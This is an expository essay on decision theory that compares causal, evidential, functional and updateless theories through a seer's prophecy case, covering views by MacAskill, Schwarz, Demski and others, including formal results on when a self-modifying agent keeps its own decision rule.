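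If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision ends, Schwarz thinks declining is intuitively better than buying, but he is open to the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On that view, CDT no longer recommends losing money, but it doesn't recommend keeping it either. Schwarz is not much troubled by the $0.20 payment, because someone who knows he is inclined to stupidly buy a box has a good reason to pay a smaller sum to avoid doing so.

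Other replies modify CDT. In one, the buyer considers several sets of probabilities reasonable and judges each option by the least favourable set. For each box, at least one set makes it probable that the box is empty, so he declines both. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that is $1,000 better than taking one on every set. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this approach as worth exploring, though it gives up the standard assumption that a rational agent has a single probability for each possibility.

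They are less satisfied with a policy-based version, in which the agent follows the policy it would have committed to just before its first decision. Such an agent avoids paying the $0.20, because a policy of declining everything is clearly better. This doesn't help with the single offer, since the seller made her prediction before the buyer had any decision to make. The version in the table declines that offer only because it sets the policy before the prediction.

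If the first decision sets the starting point, a trivial earlier decision can also change what someone should do in Newcomb's problem, which is strange. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On this rule he should take one box, because the peppermint decision moves the starting point to before the scan. If he had never faced that decision, he should take both boxes.

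Oesterheld and Conitzer call the single offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That description seems fair for a version of CDT that uses the buyer's initial probabilities, since that version recommends a purchase he will regret as soon as he pays. The description is too strong for Schwarz's version, which doesn't recommend the purchase.

Schwarz thinks a case of Gallow's is more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. She has put nothing in that box, $100 in the one after it, and a $100 debt in the one before it. If the agent takes A and keeps it, A is empty and B contains $100. If the agent takes A and swaps, B is empty and A contains the debt. Swapping looks $40 better either way, so CDT recommends it whichever choice the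 agent settles on, and even if the agent is undecided. CDT agents usually lose $60, while EDT agents keep their first box and break even.

Schwarz defends swapping by comparing the case to Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts the debt in the first box of people she expects to swap, and nothing in the first box of people she expects to keep it. He argues that CDT agents therefore start with worse boxes and do the best they can with them.

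## Advice to an agent and the design of an agent

Schwarz defends swapping by judging an agent on what it does with the boxes it has, while critics of CDT judge the same agent by how people who decide as it does usually end up. The conclusion of the average-outcome argument is that CDT is irrational and that agents should abandon it. But "irrational" could describe an act, a way of making decisions or a kind of person, and the prophecy case supports a different verdict on each.

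### Acts, procedures and dispositions

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which is the standard that a right choice meets, and a decision procedure, which is the method someone follows to reach a choice. In chess, the standard of success is checkmating the opponent first, but a player will do better by following rules such as "don't bring your queen out too early" than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, someone could meet the utilitarian standard by maximising total wellbeing in every choice without having heard of utilitarianism.

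A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way, whatever its cause. A shopkeeper who would pay the seer out of superstition has the disposition to pay, even though he calculated nothing.

| What we evaluate | In the prophecy case | What is best for the shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| An act | Burning or keeping the 10 after the prophecy | Keeping it, which leaves him with a loss of 100 instead of 110 |
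| A disposition | Being a payer or a refuser when the seer studies him | Being a payer, with an expected loss of 1.1 instead of 99 |
| A decision procedure | The method he uses for all his choices | Depends on what else he will face and how much effort the method takes |

The last row has no fixed answer because a procedure also has to work outside the market square. MacAskill says that he relies on rules of thumb rather than following CDT, EDT or FDT, since no brain could do the calculations at every moment. The best procedure also depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any parent would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if parents should hide the correct theory from their children. MacAskill replies that the theory he would want a daughter to follow depends on where she lives. For example, he would want her to follow anything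 other than FDT if people there burned its followers at the stake.

If premise 1 is true, it follows directly from the averages that being a refuser is a bad disposition. Concluding that CDT is a bad procedure also requires that the shopkeeper be likely enough to meet such seers. Concluding that it is irrational to keep the 10 on Wednesday requires a further premise connecting an act's rationality to the value of the disposition or procedure behind it. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly assume such a connection. They evaluate procedures by their results, and acts by whether the best procedure would produce them. CDT and EDT evaluate acts directly, so he finds it odd to present FDT as their rival.

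### Letting both theories be right

On a compatibilist view, UDT and CDT can both be right, because UDT is about which policy to install in an agent and CDT is about which act is rational once the agent has to choose.

MacAskill's version is Global CDT, which applies the causal standard to anything one might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. It can imply that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act even though one should be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person one is. Likewise, the shopkeeper should be a payer, even though a payer acts irrationally when he burns his 10. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because he is calling the disposition rational and only the act irrational.

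Cole Wyeth's *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* similarly distinguishes between theories of the best actions, the best policies, which choose actions, and the best agents, which implement policies. Wyeth notes that people can't edit their own brains in fine detail, so a theory of the best agent is more useful to someone building an agent than to someone who already is one.

Compatibilists and followers of UDT can agree on much about how to design an agent. One forum commenter who leans towards CDT says he wouldn't build AI systems that consistently act as CDT recommends. But Global CDT and UDT don't always favour the same disposition. Global CDT evaluates a disposition by what it causes, and if the seer made her prediction before the shopkeeper was born, nothing about his character caused it. Global CDT then favours a disposition to refuse, while UDT still favours paying.

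The two answers are also hard to use together. Suppose an adviser stands in the market square and tells everyone who hears the prophecy to keep the 10, and everyone listens to her. As advice about an act, this is correct and saves each hearer 10. But it turns people who would have paid into refusers, and because the seer takes the adviser into account, their expected loss rises from 1.1 to 99. Before the seer studied them, each would have been willing to pay up to 97.9 to have the adviser leave town. A compatibilist can accept this and say that each piece of advice is good even though the adviser's presence is bad. It follows that a shopkeeper can't have the best disposition while being ready to act on the best advice about acts.

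### Commitment theory

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* treats views like UDT as theories of commitment rather than decision theories. It starts from the agreed point that people would often benefit from binding themselves, and proposes a single "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance.

One of its examples is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive, though she can't make him pay. A traveller who made the great commitment before entering the desert pays anyway, and if he were someone who wouldn't pay, he would probably be dead. On this proposal, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how people should force their future selves to be irrational.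 The practical recommendations are the same as FDT's, but nobody has to claim that burning the 10 is rational.

The post presents the great commitment as good by definition. It is also good by CDT's standard for a shopkeeper who makes it on Monday afternoon, before the seer studies him. But if he first considers it on Wednesday, when the run has already started, it commits him to burning 10 for nothing. By CDT's standard he should exempt this seer, just as a CDT agent that rewrites its own program exempts predictors who have already examined it. The post argues that humans hardly need to worry about such exemptions, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail. That is plausible for real people, but the prophecy case stipulates a seer who has predicted the shopkeeper in that much detail.

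People may also be unable to keep such a commitment. The post compares it to deciding in the evening to get up early, and leaves it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep it when facing the bomb in Bomb*. Burning 10 would be much easier. It is also unclear what the commitment covers. One reader asked whether they had now committed to always saying $9 in an ultimatum game over $10. The answer depends on how other players would have responded to the commitment. Until someone works that out, which the post treats as a task for commitment theory, the commitment has little definite content.

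Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational", because Dai regards rationality as a core part of what people should do. Before conceding that people should force their future selves to be irrational, Dai wanted to rule out the simpler account that they should always do what is rational. The post's author replied that one could instead say that rationality has two facets, and defended the new framing mainly as a way to start conversations. Dai worried that the framing would win more acceptance in the short run but cause more confusion later. The author doesn't hold the view either, and expects it to fail in the end because nobody can avoid metaphysical questions, such as whether the other possible outcomes are real.

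Commitment theory is too weak to defend the average-outcome argument. It gives people a reason to become payers, and those who have become payers a kind of loyalty to their past selves. But it gives a shopkeeper who never made the commitment no reason to pay, and the argument was supposed to show that he is irrational for not paying.

### Putting an agent into a problem

In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against the compatibilist view. He describes three stances that people take towards decision theory. On the advice stance, decision theory is the study of good advice in general. On the design stance, it is the study of how to build something that chooses well. On the naturalist stance, it describes agency, a phenomenon in the world, more abstractly than psychology does.

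An adviser needs to know only what an agent believes and wants at one moment and what options it has. Demski calls these together a decision-point. At the shopkeeper's decision-point on Wednesday, he is sure that the 100 is gone and can keep or burn 10. If that is the whole problem, UDT seems to address a different one.

Demski thinks it isn't the whole problem, because it leaves out how an agent could get there. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he asks anyone who states a decision problem to have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it. The later essay makes this a definition. A decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. A decision problem is a process, possibly with some randomness, that takes any decision procedure and returns what happens. The process can run the procedure at several decision-points, but it can't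 inspect the code, which has much the same purpose as the fairness test. The prophecy case fits this definition:

1. Run the shopkeeper's procedure on "the seer has made the prophecy" and record whether it returns "pay" or "refuse".
2. Use that answer as the seer's prediction with a probability of 99%, and the opposite answer otherwise.
3. If the prediction is "pay", the seer stays silent and he loses nothing.
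4. If the prediction is "refuse", she speaks and he loses 100. Run the procedure on the same input again to determine whether he burns the 10.

Any procedure can go into this process. One that returns "pay" loses 1.1 on average, and one that returns "refuse" loses 99.

Some familiar decision problems are inconsistent with certain decision procedures. In the smoking lesion problem, a CDT agent smokes and knows that it will. If everyone reasoned like this agent, people without the lesion would smoke too, and smoking would no longer be a sign of cancer. The agent therefore has to disbelieve the statistics or conclude that they don't apply to it. Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent when the agent's beliefs match what happens when it faces the problem. He thinks it is unfair to misinform an agent about its situation and then blame it for the result.

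He offers two definitions of calibration, which treat the hearer of the prophecy differently. Under **observation calibration**, each run of the procedure comes with an observation, and the agent's beliefs must match the frequencies among cases where that observation is true. Everyone the seer really speaks to loses 100, so a hearer who is certain of the loss is calibrated, whether he pays or refuses. The seer also ran the hearer's procedure in her head, perhaps before deciding to say nothing, but those runs don't count against his calibration.

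Under **subjective-state calibration**, an agent's beliefs have to match the frequencies among all cases in which it has those beliefs, including cases that occur only in the seer's imagination. The seer imagines telling all 100,000 payers and then speaks to 1,000 of them. If every imagined payer were certain that he had lost the 100, this belief would be false in 99% of cases. A calibrated payer can be certain only that he seems to have heard the prophecy. He has to give the loss a probability of 1%, while a refuser has to give it 99%. Agents with these beliefs can have reason to pay without setting aside any evidence, much as in the reply that the hearer might be a simulation.

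The 1% comes from counting each shopkeeper once. If we instead count each occasion on which a payer has the belief, there are 101,000 occasions, and 2,000 of them involve a payer the seer speaks to, so the figure is about 2%. Demski dislikes having to include a view on how to count in the definition. He also notes that under subjective-state calibration, a predictor can change what an agent has to believe by imagining a situation, even without acting on the result. This doesn't happen under observation calibration.

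Demski thinks observation calibration is probably the more general notion. Essentially any problem that meets the other condition can be reinterpreted to meet observation calibration, while the reverse seems to require limits on what predictors may imagine. He concludes that if people accept observation calibration for this reason and judge procedures by average performance, UDT is optimal and the compatibilist can no longer say that the theories answer different questions.

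Compatibilists reject the step about average performance. MacAskill can agree that Demski has described a proper trial of decision procedures, and that payers win it, while denying that the trial determines which acts are rational. Demski's definition does remove the excuse that CDT agents lose 99 because someone misinformed them, since the prophecy case is calibrated for both payers and refusers.

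David Lewis resisted restrictions like calibration. Defenders of EDT had argued that a fully rational agent, who knows its own mind, could never face a Newcomb problem. Lewis replied that we can still ask "what choice would be rational for the partly rational agent". Demski thinks this question is natural for someone advising agents who already have flaws, but that a designer has no reason to build those flaws in. He also accepts that calibration is an idealisation. Real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and Bayesian updating doesn't always correct them, so he would eventually replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent can learn.

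### Advice that sets an agent against itself

Demski considers the naturalist stance the most important source of objections to compatibilism. The many parts of an agent in nature serve shared purposes and seldom work against each other. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. *Coherent Care* extends this to an agent's decisions at different times, and requires that good advice not set them against each other. CDT seems to violate this requirement, because on Monday it recommends paying the banker to prevent the choice it would recommend on Wednesday.

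One test for such conflict that Demski considers is whether the agent could behave differently and do better by the preferences it has at every point where it decides. Suppose the banker charges 50. A CDT shopkeeper pays the fee on Monday, and if the seer then misjudges him, he loses 160 in total. He fails the test because, if he had kept the 50 and been willing to burn the 10 without being forced, he would have been 50 better off by both Monday's calculation and Wednesday's.

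If there is no banker, someone who refuses to pay passes the test, because his only decision comes after the prophecy, and by his preferences at that point, paying is worse by 10. The test therefore counts against CDT as a guide to a series of decisions, but it doesn't give the shopkeeper who first hears of the seer on Wednesday any reason to pay.

Demski also sketches a looser kind of shared purpose that leaves room for updating. An agent's decisions could share an uncertainty about what to care about, which different observations could resolve differently. In counterfactual mugging, an agent may want utility only in the real world, and may treat the coin's result as part of what determines which world matters. When it sees tails, it can keep its $100 without betraying anything it cared about before. An agent is completely updateful if every fact bears on what it cares about, and completely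 updateless if it has no uncertainty about what it cares about. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details.

The shopkeeper could offer the same defence, that he cares only about the world in which the seer has spoken. The defence is weaker for him, because his own policy largely determines whether the seer speaks, whereas the agent's policy has no effect on how the coin lands.

### Theories that recommend their own replacement

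In a forum exchange about "Don't Make Things Worse", the commenter who leans towards CDT tried to state exactly what critics would need in order to refute CDT as a standard for acts. His reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents who use CDT as their procedure expect less utility over their lives than agents who use certain others.
2. Agents should use whichever procedure gives them the most expected utility.
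3. So agents should not use CDT as their procedure.
4. If agents should not use a theory as their procedure, the theory is not the correct standard of rational choice.
5. So CDT is not the correct standard.

Step 4 is the premise that a correct theory can't recommend its own replacement. The first three steps are enough to conclude that agents should stop deciding by CDT, but critics need step 4, or something equally strong, to conclude that CDT is wrong about which acts are rational. Premise 4 of the average-outcome argument, that a theory is irrational when its followers do badly, obscures this step.

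The commenter rejects step 4 because he finds "Don't Make Things Worse" much more compelling. The two principles conflict in the prophecy case, where anyone who follows "Don't Make Things Worse" has a reason on Monday to become someone who will break it. Another participant doubts that the intuition behind the rule is that precise. It seems about as natural to say that a rational person wouldn't do what will definitely make things worse, and CDT violates that version when it recommends becoming a payer. The same participant suggests that no standard may have every property people want, just as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no ranked voting system meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

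Without restrictions, step 4 is false, since the eccentric who pays people to give up UDT is a counterexample. The step is more plausible if it covers only rewards for what people would do. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) defends a more modest claim. It calls a decision theory self-recommending if the theory permits choosing itself when used to choose among decision theories. Pettigrew shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this condition, and argues that the failure counts against them. A causal decision theorist can accept that such a failure counts against CDT but hold that CDT's merits outweigh it.

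### Agents that would keep their own rule

UDT avoids this cost under certain assumptions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent that can modify itself would not want to. Their aim is to learn whether an AI system with desirable properties would keep them. They prove their theorems for two versions of UDT, and note that a CDT agent would want to modify itself in Newcomb's problem.

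They represent a policy as a list that pairs each observation with an act. Some acts modify the agent by changing other entries in the list. For each such act, another act looks the same from outside but changes no entries, as when a robot only pretends to use a soldering iron on its circuits. Any policy that includes self-modification therefore has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it.

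The first theorem concerns the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. A policy that includes self-modification is then exactly as good as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For example, the UDT shopkeeper at the bank gains nothing by signing the order, because being willing to pay leads to the same behaviour. The assumption excludes the case of the eccentric, who rewards something other than behaviour.

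Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that fixes every entry in one calculation never has to trust its later self, and no real agent could do such a calculation. They want a theorem for an agent that can't foresee exactly what it will later choose, so they turn to Dai's original version of UDT. An agent following that version chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself, which would give it a reason to change.

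Their first theorem about it rules out such failures by assuming, in effect, that the agent believes its own decisions are good. A further theorem lets the agent reason about its own procedure, but needs five assumptions. Each modification can change only one entry and can't trigger another modification. Modifying an entry is worth exactly as much as already having the new entry. The agent knows that it follows UDT, and it expects its separate choices to fit together. It also expects at least as much from its later choice as it would if it already knew which option was best. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe all their proofs as sketches.

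An agent that keeps its rule can still learn, but it updates on evidence exactly when the predictor does. In one example, Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias and first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. The agent pays $10 if the coin lands heads, and receives $100 after tails if it would have paid. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, a UDT agent uses them to estimate the bias and pays only if the chance of heads seems to be below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores the ones it saw and pays.

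The theorems evaluate policies by the agent's own prior, so they don't show that the prior is any good. Demski and colleagues warn that the early beliefs of an agent with limited time to think could be almost anything. For example, a UDT shopkeeper might refuse to pay because he wrongly thinks most seers are perverse. If his prior meets the first theorem's assumption, he has no more reason to replace his rule than a well-informed shopkeeper who pays.
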